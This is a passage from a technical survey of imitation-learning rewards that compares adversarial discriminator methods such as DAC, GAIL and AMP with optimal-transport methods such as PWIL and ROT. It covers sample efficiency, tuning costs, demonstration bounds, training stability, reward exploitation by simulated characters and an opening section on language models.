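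In 2018, DAC achieved a larger reduction in environment interaction by learning off-policy. It trains the policy with TD3, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, and draws the discriminator's learner samples from the same buffer. The current discriminator rescores old steps each time training reuses them, so the policy never learns from an out-of-date reward.

In theory, DAC should also give each stored step a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to produce it. Kostrikov and colleagues left these weights out because they are hard to estimate and could make the discriminator's updates erratic. Even without them, DAC cut the number of environment steps by a factor of 10 on average and beat GAIL on every task when training stopped at one million steps.

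Both methods learn from a discriminator, so this gain came from reusing data. Early adversarial imitation was therefore slow largely because its algorithms were on-policy.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, point out that reusing old samples for training changes the objective, so the policy is no longer guaranteed to recover the expert's behaviour. They add that a changing reward can slow the learning of a value function or even make it diverge.

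One method trains a discriminator once, before practice begins, to distinguish the expert's actions from random actions in the same states. During practice, the frozen discriminator sorts each step into one of two buffers. Steps that look like the expert's earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The derivation assumes a deterministic expert. On many control tasks, this method outperformed several off-policy versions of adversarial imitation, so a discriminator can teach quickly without training throughout practice.

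### PWIL against DAC

In 2020, Dadashi and colleagues compared DAC with PWIL, the transport reward that matches frames greedily. They used six simulated bodies and ten random seeds, and stopped training after one million steps, or 2.5 million for the humanoid:

| Task | Faster learner | Higher final score |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | DAC | PWIL |
| Ant | DAC | PWIL |
| Reacher | DAC | DAC |
| Hopper | Similar | PWIL |
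| Walker2d | Similar | Similar |
| Humanoid | PWIL (DAC learned little) | PWIL |

DAC learned faster on three tasks, but PWIL performed better by the end of training on four. PWIL was also the first method to consistently make the humanoid run from one demonstration.

PWIL and DAC differed in more than their rewards. DAC used TD3, while PWIL used D4PG, another off-policy algorithm, and started with 50,000 expert state-action pairs in its replay buffer. In the PWIL paper's ablations, some simplified versions of PWIL learned faster than DAC on Half-Cheetah and Ant, so DAC's lead on those bodies depended on details of PWIL's design. When Dadashi and colleagues trained PWIL with TD3, it still reached roughly expert performance on Hopper, Ant, Half-Cheetah and Reacher. On Walker2d, some runs succeeded and others did poorly.

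### How ROT combines transport with cloning

Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), the method from *Watch and Match*, produced some of the largest reported speed-ups in 2022. During practice, each update to the cloned policy increases

(1 − λ) · average value of the policy's actions − αλ · cloning error,

where α is fixed at 0.03. The weight λ is the share of sampled states in which the value function rates the cloned policy's action above the current policy's. While the cloned policy looks better, λ is high and the update keeps the learner close to the demonstrations. As the learner overtakes the cloned policy, λ falls and the transport reward takes over. This rule matched or beat a hand-tuned schedule for reducing the cloning term.

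Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on 20 simulated tasks with camera images. They counted the steps each method took to reach 90% of the expert's performance and compared ROT with the strongest baseline on each task. ROT was 7.8 times faster on average.

Much of that average comes from two tasks. ROT learned to close a drawer 50 times faster and to spin an object with a finger 35 times faster. The median speed-up was about 3.7 times. On a pushing task, ROT was slower, taking 1.1 million steps against DAC's 600,000. On two tasks, neither ROT nor the baseline reached 90%, and the paper counts these as ties. On nine other tasks, the baseline had not reached 90% when training ended, so its true time is unknown and the average probably understates ROT's speed-up.

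### How much of ROT's speed comes from the reward

The 7.8-fold figure comes from a comparison with DAC and a plain transport method, neither of which used cloning. It therefore measures the combined effect of the transport reward and the cloning.

Without cloning, the transport reward had no consistent advantage in speed, as a comparison of the two baselines shows. On the ten DeepMind Control suite tasks, plain transport was the stronger baseline on five and DAC on the other five. On the seven Meta-World tasks, neither baseline reached 90% within the million steps allowed.

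Haldar and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy made little difference when they then trained with the transport reward alone. The value function starts out untrained, so its first signals are poor and the policy quickly loses what it learned from cloning. Adding the cloning term when training a policy from scratch helped, but learning was fastest with both the cloned start and the cloning term.

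The same additions also sped up an agent that learned from the task's true reward. An agent trained with almost any reward could therefore gain part of ROT's speed, provided the demonstrations include actions.

RDAC provides the fairest comparison between the two kinds of reward because it gives DAC the same behavior-cloned starting policy and behavior-cloning term as ROT. In simulation, RDAC learned faster than DAC, but ROT was more stable than RDAC and, on average, learned faster.

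The difference was much larger on the real robot arm. In the 14-task test described earlier, RDAC had the same single demonstration per task and the same hour of practice as ROT:

| Method | Reward during practice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ROT | Transport | 90.1% |
| Cloning | No practice | 36.1% |
| RDAC | Discriminator | 14.6% |

RDAC started from the cloned policy, and an hour of practice under the discriminator reward made the robot perform worse than that policy. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to slow learning at the beginning. The hour contained only about 6,000 steps, whereas the fewest they list for DAC on any simulated task is 400,000. The experiment is good evidence that a transport reward can improve a cloned policy sooner than a discriminator reward can, but it doesn't show how RDAC would have done with a week of practice.

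ROT also needs recorded actions, so it can't train a walker from motion capture, which doesn't include them. Later transport methods such as OOPS don't need actions, though OOPS learned from the bodies' exact states, which is easier than learning from camera images.

### Counting the tuning runs

DAC's published settings worked poorly on the humanoid, so Dadashi and colleagues tried every combination of three values for each of six settings. This took 729 runs of 2.5 million steps each, or about 1.8 billion environment steps. Only seven runs ended with a score above 1,000, while a humanoid that only stands scores about 5,000.

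Dadashi and colleagues contrast the DAC search with PWIL, whose reward has only two settings. But only two of the six settings in the DAC search belonged to the discriminator. The other four belonged to the reinforcement learning algorithm. PWIL's algorithm also needed tuning, and the candidate values listed for it make 192 combinations.

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, gave every method the same tuning budget. They rebuilt six imitation methods on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that encourages varied actions. For each number of demonstrations, an automatic search tried 30 configurations per method. One configuration had to serve all four simulated bodies, and the search judged it by its lowest score. The researchers then trained ten seeds with the best configuration for one million steps. These are the average scores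 of the middle half of the runs:

| Demonstrations | Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | GAIL | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| 5 | PWIL | 3,168 | 10,776 | 3,530 | 3,679 |
| 5 | AdRIL | 1,192 | 37 | 3,584 | 169 |
| 5 | Cloning | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| 25 | GAIL | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |
| 25 | PWIL | 5,040 | 10,786 | 3,418 | 3,855 |
| 25 | AdRIL | 5,246 | 11,244 | 3,580 | 4,963 |
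| 25 | Cloning | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |

GAIL did best overall, which reverses much of PWIL's earlier advantage over DAC. This test used an off-policy version of GAIL with many later improvements, including DAC's absorbing states. PWIL came close on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, but with five demonstrations it fell well behind on Ant and Walker2d. On those two, PWIL had earlier depended on starting with expert data in the replay buffer. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank left that step out to make the methods more comparable, which may explain part of the gap.

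The comparison was also uneven, even though each method had the same budget of 30 configurations. The search ranges drew on Orsini and colleagues' much larger study of settings for adversarial imitation, and PWIL had no comparable earlier work. The table therefore shows what an engineer could expect from each method at the time, but is weaker evidence about the rewards themselves.

AdRIL, which trains no discriminator, matched GAIL with 25 demonstrations and needed fewer steps to do so. Swamy and colleagues warn that its one sensitive setting, the number of policy updates between reward changes, needs careful tuning, and a bad choice can make the policy collapse.

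The off-policy versions of GMMIL and RED scored close to zero on most tasks. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank had made the original on-policy versions work but could not get the off-policy versions to learn reliably. A reward that works with an on-policy algorithm can therefore fail when the algorithm is changed to save environment steps.

### How many demonstrations a longer task needs

GAIL scored about as well with five demonstrations as with 25, while cloning failed with five and came close to expert scores with 25 on three of the four bodies. Discriminator rewards clearly need fewer demonstrations here, but many older experiments exaggerate the difference. The DAC and PWIL papers kept only every twentieth step of most demonstrations. This removes 95% of cloning's training examples, but the remaining steps still span the whole movement, so a discriminator can compare the learner with all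 of it. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full recordings.

Theory gives a more general account of how the need for demonstrations grows. Suppose a task has T steps and K possible states, the reward is at most 1 per step, and the learner has N demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that a cloned policy's expected shortfall is at most about

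KT²/N,

ignoring constants and a logarithm. In the worst case, no method that learns only from the recordings can do much better. At any given step, the chance of reaching a state that no demonstration covers is roughly K/N, which takes the place of the slip probability ε in the earlier cliff example.

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has a different bound. N demonstrations estimate how often the expert visits each state at a given step, with an error of about √(K/N). If the learner matches this estimate perfectly, it loses about that much at every step, so its total shortfall is about

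T√(K/N).

The paper proved a bound of this form for a deterministic expert and a learner that already knows how its actions change the environment. An adversarial learner has to discover the effects of its actions through practice. The bound applies to such a learner only if it practises enough, its discriminator can detect every relevant difference, and training finds the best match. None of these conditions is certain with neural networks.

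To compare the bounds, suppose we allow an average loss of δ per step. Cloning then needs about KT/δ demonstrations, while matching needs about K/δ². With 50 states and δ = 0.1, the requirements are:

| Task length | Cloning | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 steps | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 500,000 | 5,000 |

By this measure, matching does not need more demonstrations for longer tasks. But halving the error tolerance δ doubles the number of demonstrations cloning needs and quadruples the number matching needs, so cloning has the better bound on short tasks that need high accuracy.

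These numbers are far larger than the five demonstrations that were enough for GAIL. The bounds cover the worst case and assume that states are unrelated, whereas a neural network can apply what it learns in one pose to similar poses. The cloning bound also treats each step as a separate problem. A walker repeats nearly the same stride, so a longer recording contains more examples of the same choices. The real growth may therefore be much slower.

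### Computing time in large simulations

DAC's tenfold reduction in environment steps matters less when simulation is fast. Simulators can now run thousands of bodies in parallel on GPUs, and most work on imitating motion uses PPO because it is stable. Researchers have recently begun to test whether off-policy learning still helps in this setting.

Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025) used AMP's motion discriminator with SAC instead of PPO in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*. A simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 robot learned to walk and trot from less than two seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd. The SAC version earned a higher discriminator reward on flat ground and on waves up to 3 cm high, and a slightly higher total reward on flat ground. But it took longer to learn a good policy than the PPO version, which Lessa and colleagues call the main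 limitation of their approach. Training on the two gaits took about six billion steps and 40 hours.

The higher discriminator reward is weak evidence of closer imitation. Each version trains its own discriminator, so a policy can score well because its discriminator is easier to fool. Lessa and colleagues compared the SAC policy's joint movements with the dog's and found a close match, but reported no such comparison for PPO.

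Simulating many robots at once may also limit what SAC gains from old data. The paper gives two sizes for the replay buffer, one million steps and ten million. With 4,096 robots each acting 33 times a second, even the larger buffer holds only about 74 seconds of experience per robot.

The choice of algorithm can affect the results even when the reward stays the same. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compares three algorithms using DeepMimic's tracking reward on a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, with 13 clips and five seeds per clip. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, compared with 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3. All three used the same settings file, which may have suited PPO better.

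*Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), which used no imitation reward, found the reverse ranking. SAC and TD3 converged in about 12 hours and produced runners that covered around 100 metres in 10 seconds. PPO took 36 to 48 hours, and its runners covered about 60 metres. Running the simulator took most of the computing time, so algorithms that needed fewer steps finished sooner. When updating the networks takes most of the time, reusing old data can reduce the number of simulator steps without shortening training.

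Computing the reward also takes time. PWIL compares each new step with every expert state-action pair that still has weight left to match, so with 25 full demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, the first step of every rollout requires 25,000 distance calculations. A discriminator takes the same time to score a step regardless of how many demonstrations it has trained on. Learning the reward in advance doesn't necessarily save time either, since SMP takes longer to train than AMP.

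Newer comparisons control for more of these differences. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) describes using the same SAC code to rebuild every method that practises, so that only the reward differs. *FOCUS* (2026) gives all its baselines the same eight demonstrations and includes data collection and pretraining in its plotted computing times. A curve that started at the first practice step would omit the computing that some methods do beforehand to prepare their reward.

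## How stable each kind of reward is

Two training runs with the same code and settings can end very differently because their random numbers differ, and a run that is going well can later lose its progress. A method is stable if neither happens often.

Li and colleagues rate discriminator methods as hard to keep stable and tracking methods as stable but sensitive to the designer's choices. The discriminator has a reputation for instability because it can fail in several ways, each with its own cause and remedies.

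### A reward that moves while the value function learns

When the discriminator changes, the value function's predictions of long-run reward become out of date.

If the discriminator scores the walker's stride at 0.75, GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), gives a reward of 1.39 per step. With γ = 0.99, a walker that keeps using that stride has a value of 139. As the walker comes to use the stride as often as the expert does, the score falls towards 0.5, which lowers the reward towards 0.69 and the true value towards 69. A value function fitted to the earlier rewards then predicts about twice the correct value, even though the walking is no worse.

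The correction is slow because value functions usually learn partly from their own predictions. The training target for a state is the latest reward plus γ times the predicted value of the next state. Here that is 0.69 + 0.99 × 139, or about 138. A full update closes only 1% of the gap, and closing half takes about 69 updates, by which time the discriminator has changed again.

The typical symptom of an unstable reward is a policy that gets worse although its environment has not changed. Orsini and colleagues saw an extreme case when they started training from a cloned policy. The policy usually got worse quickly, because the first updates relied on a value function and a discriminator that still had random weights.

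One remedy is to make the discriminator change more slowly. AMP stores the character's past transitions in a replay buffer and trains the discriminator on samples from it. If the buffer holds 100 rounds of rollouts, a new round replaces only about 1% of its contents. Peng and colleagues say the buffer keeps the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch.

A discriminator can also learn too slowly to keep up with the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial imitation to language models, warns that updating the discriminator only once per policy update can leave the reward noisy and easy to exploit. It uses replay buffers and updates the discriminator several times per policy update. Orsini and colleagues found that doubling the number of discriminator updates helped slightly on tasks with a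 simulated robot hand.

Another approach removes the discriminator, which leaves one fewer network to train at the same time. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) builds constant rewards into the value function's training targets, using log 1 = 0 for every expert step and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for every learner step. But as in SQIL, the reward depends on who took the step, so the average reward for an expert-like action still shifts as the learner takes it more often.

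### Saturation and its opposite

Early in training, the walker falls within a second while the expert keeps walking, so almost any feature separates the two. The discriminator soon gives every learner transition a score near zero. If a fall scores 0.001 and a stumble that nearly recovers scores 0.002, GAIL's formula gives them rewards of 0.001 and 0.002, a difference that training noise can easily hide.

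AIRL's logit reward keeps the two transitions further apart, at −6.9 and −6.2, but their order may still be meaningless. Both come from the learner and carry the same label, so the training data provide no evidence that the stumble is better. Li and colleagues report that saturation is worst in difficult settings such as rough terrain and manipulation, where the learner most needs guidance.

Xu and Karamouzas (2021) also describe the opposite failure in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*. If the discriminator is too weak to tell the learner's motion from the reference motion, the learner becomes "self-satisfied", their term for an agent that earns a good reward for a poor imitation and stops improving.

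Changing the discriminator's loss can reduce saturation. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the learner's scores drop towards minus infinity, so training keeps pushing them down. AMP's squared-error loss instead pulls a score of −3 back up to its target of −1. AMP's reward formula is also steepest at −1, so raising a transition's score from −0.9 to −0.8 raises its reward from 0.10 to 0.19. *Hiking in the Wild* gives this non-saturating behaviour as its reason for using the same loss and reward formulas. However, squared error alone does not solve the problem, because a discriminator that scored every learner transition at exactly −1 would still give a reward of zero everywhere.

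Xu and Karamouzas use a hinge loss, which ignores any sample that the discriminator already scores beyond +1 or −1 on the correct side. They also average the scores of several discriminators, so one overconfident discriminator has less influence on the reward. These discriminators share their early layers but have separate final layers with different random starting weights.

A Wasserstein loss replaces the classifier with a scoring function that has no target scores. Training raises the function's average score on the expert's data and lowers it on the learner's, with a limit on how steeply the score can change. On a line with the expert at 0, the learner at 10 and a maximum slope of 1, the best function scores the expert 0 and the learner −10. If the learner moves from 10 to 9, its score rises by 1, no matter how easily a classifier could tell the learner from the expert.

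Without the slope limit, the function could make the gap between expert and learner arbitrarily large, but the limit is hard to enforce in a neural network. Chang and colleagues argue that these methods are hard to optimise and tune, and cite evidence that the trained networks estimate the Wasserstein distance poorly.

### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator's score from changing steeply as its input changes. AMP adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

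(w/2) · E_expert[ ‖∇D(φ)‖² ],

where φ is the list of features for two consecutive states, ∇D(φ) is the slope of the score with respect to those features, and w = 10. A slope of 2 at a recorded transition adds 20 to the loss, while a slope of 0.2 adds only 0.2. For comparison, scoring a recorded transition at −1 instead of +1 costs 4.

AMP applies the penalty only to recorded transitions to avoid overshooting. If the expert leans forward by 5 degrees and the discriminator's score is still rising at that angle, the policy can score higher by leaning to 7 degrees. The discriminator then lowers its score for 7 degrees, the policy swings back, and the two can oscillate without settling. If the score is flat at 5 degrees, it doesn't push the policy to lean further.

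When Peng and colleagues removed parts of AMP one at a time, the gradient penalty proved the most important. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training, the final motions had visible flaws, and the characters learned many skills substantially more slowly.

Other methods apply the penalty differently:

| Method | Where the penalty applies | Preferred slope |
|---|---|---|
| AMP | Recorded transitions | 0 |
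| *Push the Limit* | Recorded and learner transitions | 0 |
| Xu and Karamouzas | Blends of recorded and learner motion | 1 |

*Push the Limit* (2026), which trains a full-scale humanoid robot to sprint and take sharp corners, applies its penalty to both sources of data to smooth the score well away from the recordings. A preferred slope of 1 instead keeps the score changing between the learner's motion and the expert's, so a learner far from the expert's motion still gets a signal.

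### Diffusion and flow models as discriminators

Some researchers change the discriminator's network instead of its loss. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build a discriminator called DRAIL from a diffusion model. To score a state-action pair, the algorithm adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise twice, once with a label for expert data and once with a label for learner data. If L₊ is the error with the expert label and L₋ the error with the learner label, then

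D(s, a) = sigmoid(L₋ − L₊).

A pair with L₊ = 0.2 and L₋ = 1.2 fits the expert's data better, and D is 0.73. Lai and colleagues use the logit as the reward, which is the difference between the two errors, or 1.0 for this pair. Scoring a pair doesn't require the many denoising steps that diffusion models use to generate data.

"Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning" (DRAIL) examines what the discriminator learns in a toy problem with one state dimension and one action dimension, where the expert's data follow a broken sine wave. GAIL's discriminator overfitted, giving high scores in a narrow band around the wave and little guidance outside it. DRAIL's score fell gradually with distance from the wave. Training on noisy copies of the data probably helps make the score change gradually, as it does in NEAR.

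The benefit appeared in a task where a robot arm pushes a block to a target. When the starting states and goals varied twice as much as in the demonstrations, DRAIL still succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 79% for a diffusion model trained by cloning. DiffAIL, an earlier adversarial method whose diffusion model does not use expert and learner labels, averaged 41% and failed on two of five seeds, so a diffusion model alone is not enough to make adversarial training stable.

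In *FM-IRL*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a flow-matching model, which learns the velocities that carry random noise to realistic data. Their discriminator has the same form as DRAIL's, but L₊ and L₋ are errors in predicted velocity. They warn that such an expressive discriminator can easily overfit to the expert's data and give misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. Lai and colleagues found the same fault in GAIL's simpler network.

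Their remedy is to keep the policy near the demonstrations. The flow model generates expert-like states and actions, and the policy's objective includes a penalty,

β · E[ ‖policy's action − generated action‖² ],

where β sets its strength. The penalty works much like the cloning term in ROT, and it limits how far the policy can wander into states where the reward is unreliable. The discriminator still retrains against the learner in both DRAIL and FM-IRL, so a smoother score does not make the reward stationary.

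### Mode collapse

An ideal discriminator would strongly discourage mode collapse. Suppose the recordings show ten gaits equally often, but the learner only walks. The discriminator would give walking a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09, because the learner walks ten times as often as the expert. It would score the other nine gaits close to 1 if the learner ever produced them.

The policy has to produce a recorded skill before it can be rewarded for it. When a policy that can walk first tries to run, its motion resembles neither walking nor running, so it earns little reward and the policy returns to walking. Li and colleagues also point to a fault in the discriminator, which can score motion that resembles one example as if it resembled the whole dataset. The result is a character that moves convincingly but uses only a few of the recorded skills. Peng and colleagues note that the unused skills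 may suit the task better.

Latent skill codes give the policy a reason to behave in different ways. In adversarial skill embeddings (ASE), which *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts for robots, the policy receives a random code z along with the state. A second network, the encoder, tries to work out the code from the resulting motion. The reward is

r = discriminator reward + β · log q(z | s, s′),

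where q is the probability that the encoder gives to the correct code. ASE draws its codes from the surface of a sphere, but eight separate codes are enough to show the idea. If all eight produce the same walk, the encoder can only guess, and the added term is log(1/8) = −2.08. If each code produces its own gait, the encoder is nearly certain and the term is close to 0. After this training, a higher-level policy learns which codes to choose for a task.

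The encoder rewards a policy for producing behaviors that differ from each other, even if they don't cover the full range. Eight slightly different walks would earn as much reward as eight different gaits, so a policy could still leave out jumping.

Skill labels address this more directly when they are available. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) gives the discriminator a representation of the requested skill, so a good walk scores badly when the command is to jump. *Push the Limit* trains a separate discriminator for each skill and updates only the one for the active skill. Li and colleagues point out that collapse can still happen within a labeled category. A policy commanded to run must run, but it may learn only one of the recorded running styles.

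### Separation on irrelevant features, and a misleading loss

A discriminator saturates if it can tell the expert's data from the robot's by something unrelated to the skill, such as the lighting in camera images. The reward then stays low however well the robot moves. Recorded actions can cause the same problem.

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) provide a test case in *KlaskTron-IL*, based on Klask, a table-top game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. Their dataset contains 27 minutes of human play on a physical robot and five million steps from a trained policy. In the human data, they reconstructed each action from the change in the peg's position, so the recorded velocity almost reveals the action. They advise removing velocities from the input or checking that a method doesn't depend on them.

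GAIL's policy played badly on this benchmark, even though its training looked healthy. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%. The policy drifted passively towards the centre, and its peg ended up in its own goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for a cloned policy. It still had a goals ratio of 1.36 against the cloned policy, but that policy was also weak.

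A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every sample has a cross-entropy loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. A loss of 0.68 means that it gives the correct label a probability of about 0.51 on a typical sample, which is hardly better than guessing. A perfect imitation would produce this loss, but so would a poor one if the discriminator failed to detect the difference.

The KlaskTron result looks like a failure of the discriminator to tell the learner from the expert. The policy that generated the expert data never commanded a speed above 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while the GAIL policy commanded its maximum of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. A good classifier could have separated the two almost perfectly from speed alone. The discriminator was also set to freeze whenever its accuracy on the learner's data passed 75%, so the training procedure helped keep its accuracy low.

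Sohm and colleagues then tested the discriminator by changing only the distance between peg and ball. Its score fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned to associate staying near the ball with experts. But the logit changed by only 0.09 over the whole range, which is the difference between an output of 0.50 and one of 0.52. They do not claim that this weak signal caused the poor play, because the mismatch in speeds could also be responsible. They suggest that the discriminator may have relied on speed, but its low accuracy suggests that it made little use of speed during training.

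### What half a million agents showed

Most papers test one remedy while keeping the other choices fixed. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* varied more than 50 choices together on ten simulated tasks. These choices included four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways of regularizing the discriminator (restricting it so that it overfits less). Orsini and colleagues first trained more than 120,000 agents with every setting chosen at random. They then dropped the options that clearly did badly and trained more than 250,000 further agents. Smaller experiments brought the total above 500,000.

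The study scored each agent by its average performance at ten points during training, so faster learners scored higher. For each option, it reported the score that only the top 5% of configurations exceeded. This is roughly the score to expect from the best of 13 random configurations, so the results favour options that work without careful tuning.

Spectral normalization, which rescales each layer's weights to limit how steeply the output can change, was the best regularizer overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay came close behind. Dropout and weight decay are standard techniques, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen them used in adversarial imitation. On the four easiest tasks, regularization made little or no difference. This contradicts an earlier study that called gradient penalties necessary for off-policy adversarial imitation. That study used one configuration, whereas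 Orsini and colleagues tuned the other settings too.

Training the discriminator very slowly could partly replace regularization. Without any regularizer, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. With dropout or a gradient penalty, the learning rate mattered much less. An experiment that compared regularizers at a single learning rate could therefore rank them wrongly.

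Rescaling the inputs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a detail that papers often leave out, had some of the largest effects. It often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt a lot, depending on the task.

Several conclusions changed when people provided the demonstrations:

| Choice | Demonstrations from trained agents | Human demonstrations |
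|---|---|---|
| Regularization | Little benefit on easy tasks | Larger benefit |
| Discriminator size | Mattered little unless very small | Smaller was better |
| Best regularizer after tuning | Spectral normalization usually among the best | PUGAIL |

PUGAIL treats the learner's data as unlabelled, so the discriminator isn't trained to treat everything the learner does as wrong. A lower learning rate for the discriminator also worked better with human data.

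Orsini and colleagues think it is easier to overfit to people's habits than to a trained agent's. For example, a person may pause to think before acting, so the recording contains many idle steps and only one useful action from nearly the same state. They conclude that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones. This matters because most experiments on standard simulated bodies use trained agents as experts. But the human results come from only two tasks, and some of the hammering demonstrations were probably failures.

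### Whether a matching reward is stationary

Matching rewards have no discriminator to saturate, but researchers disagree about whether they are stationary. *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations* calls transport rewards stationary. Dadashi and colleagues call PWIL's reward non-stationary, like the rewards in adversarial methods. Chang and colleagues point out that stored transport rewards become outdated.

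These claims are compatible. The rule that turns a complete rollout and a demonstration into rewards never changes, but the reward for a single state can change because it depends on the rest of the rollout. In the earlier example, the demonstration visits 0, 3 and 7. A learner that visits 0, 4 and 1 gets −1.00 for state 4, because the optimal plan matches that state to 7. If the learner visits 0, 4 and 7 instead, the plan matches 4 to 3, and the same state earns −0.33.

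Under a transport reward, the target for a value function that receives only the current state therefore also changes with the policy, as the average reward at 4 does. But if the learner repeated an old rollout exactly, it would earn the same transport rewards as before, whereas a discriminator could score the repeat quite differently.

PWIL's reward is less stable than a tracking reward but more stable than one from full optimal transport. It depends on the rollout so far but not on later steps, so it would be stationary for a value function that also received the list of expert state-action pairs not yet matched. DeepMimic supplies the equivalent information, since its reward depends on the character's state and the phase, and the policy receives both.

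Rewards can become stale when an algorithm reuses old data. An adversarial method can rescore an old step with its current discriminator. Recomputing a transport reward for an old rollout gives the same value as before, which still describes the old policy. Chang and colleagues prove that the old rewards still give an upper bound on the current policy's distance from the expert if the policy has not got worse since. That assumption can fail if the policy gets worse during training. In their experiments, reusing old data still greatly reduced the amount of interaction with the environment needed.

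Image-based matching has another source of drift. RILIR, the method in *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations*, keeps training its image network during practice, partly through the value function's loss. The network's features determine the reward, the reward trains the value function, and the value function changes the features. To interrupt this loop, RILIR computes rewards with a separate copy of the network that it updates periodically. The reward then stays the same between updates and can jump at each one.

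### Stable rewards and unstable runs

A fixed formula does not guarantee consistent results. Chang and colleagues trained several methods on ten demonstrations without actions, using five seeds each. These are the final scores as a share of the expert's:

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOPS with TD3 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 1.05 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
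| OOPS with DDPG | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.39 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.38 | 0.21 ± 0.25 |
| PWIL, states only | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.28 |
| OPOLO | 0.66 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |

OOPS uses the same transport reward in both of its rows, but switching from DDPG to TD3, an improved version of DDPG, removed most of the variation on Walker2d and Ant. DDPG's figures on those two bodies are about what four good runs and one complete failure would produce. OPOLO uses adversarial training, yet its results varied less between seeds than those of OOPS with DDPG on every body except Hopper. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore affect stability as much as the choice of reward. Tracking rewards can be unreliable too, since about half of DeepMimic's cartwheel runs got stuck.

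PWIL fails consistently on Half-Cheetah. It scored between 0.00 and 0.01 with one, four or ten demonstrations, and its scores hardly varied between seeds. The original version, which also compares actions, does well on Half-Cheetah, so the distance between states alone seems to give poor guidance there. Chang and colleagues don't establish why.

The results on scaling and cosine distance in earlier sections suggest that the main weakness of a matching reward is the choice of distance. This choice mattered little in RILIR, where cosine distance was only slightly better than Euclidean. Visual differences caused larger problems. If a robot stands correctly in front of a new background, a distance between images can still give it a low reward. A matching reward can therefore depend on irrelevant features, as a discriminator can, although it has no training process that selects for them.

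### How learners exploit each reward

Reinforcement learning encourages any behaviour that earns reward, even if it doesn't resemble the expert's. If the reward is a fixed formula, such behaviour keeps scoring well throughout training. DeepMimic reports an example in which a character learning a backflip made a small backwards hop instead. Starting some episodes in mid-air helped the character learn the real backflip, but the formula still scored the hop almost as highly as the flip.

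Learned measures have the same weakness if they stay frozen. Huey and colleagues used a frozen joint-position network, which kept the reward high after their humanoid fell over.

A discriminator that keeps training can correct some of the reward errors that a learner exploits, because its training data comes to include the exploiting behavior, labeled as the learner's. When Mu and colleagues froze AMP's discriminator, it could no longer do this, and the policies they then trained with it rarely showed the intended walking style.

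But each discriminator update can also raise the scores of other motions, including ones in neither dataset, and the learner may find a new exploit among them. The wide fluctuations in AMP without its gradient penalty are consistent with this cycle. Peng and colleagues did not record which behaviours appeared and disappeared, so the evidence is indirect.

Retraining cannot close a loophole that comes from the reward formula, such as termination bias. *Push the Limit* reports that when style rewards could be negative, the policy learned to end episodes early. The method therefore converts the discriminator's output x into

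exp(tanh(αx)) − 1/e,

which always lies between 0 and 2.35. This creates a survival bias instead, which suits a sprinter that has to stay on its feet.

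## Imitation rewards for language models and robot foundation models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a rollout is a complete response. The expert may be a person who writes solutions or a larger model (the teacher). Training on a teacher's output is called distillation.

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on text, and the resulting model drifts for the same reason a cloned walking policy does. During training the model continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes.

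Practice is simpler for a language model than for a robot, because each action just adds a token and no physics simulator is needed. However, it is harder to measure how close the model's output is to a demonstration. Two poses with similar joint angles look alike, but two texts can contradict each other even if they share nearly every word, and two correct answers can have few words in common.

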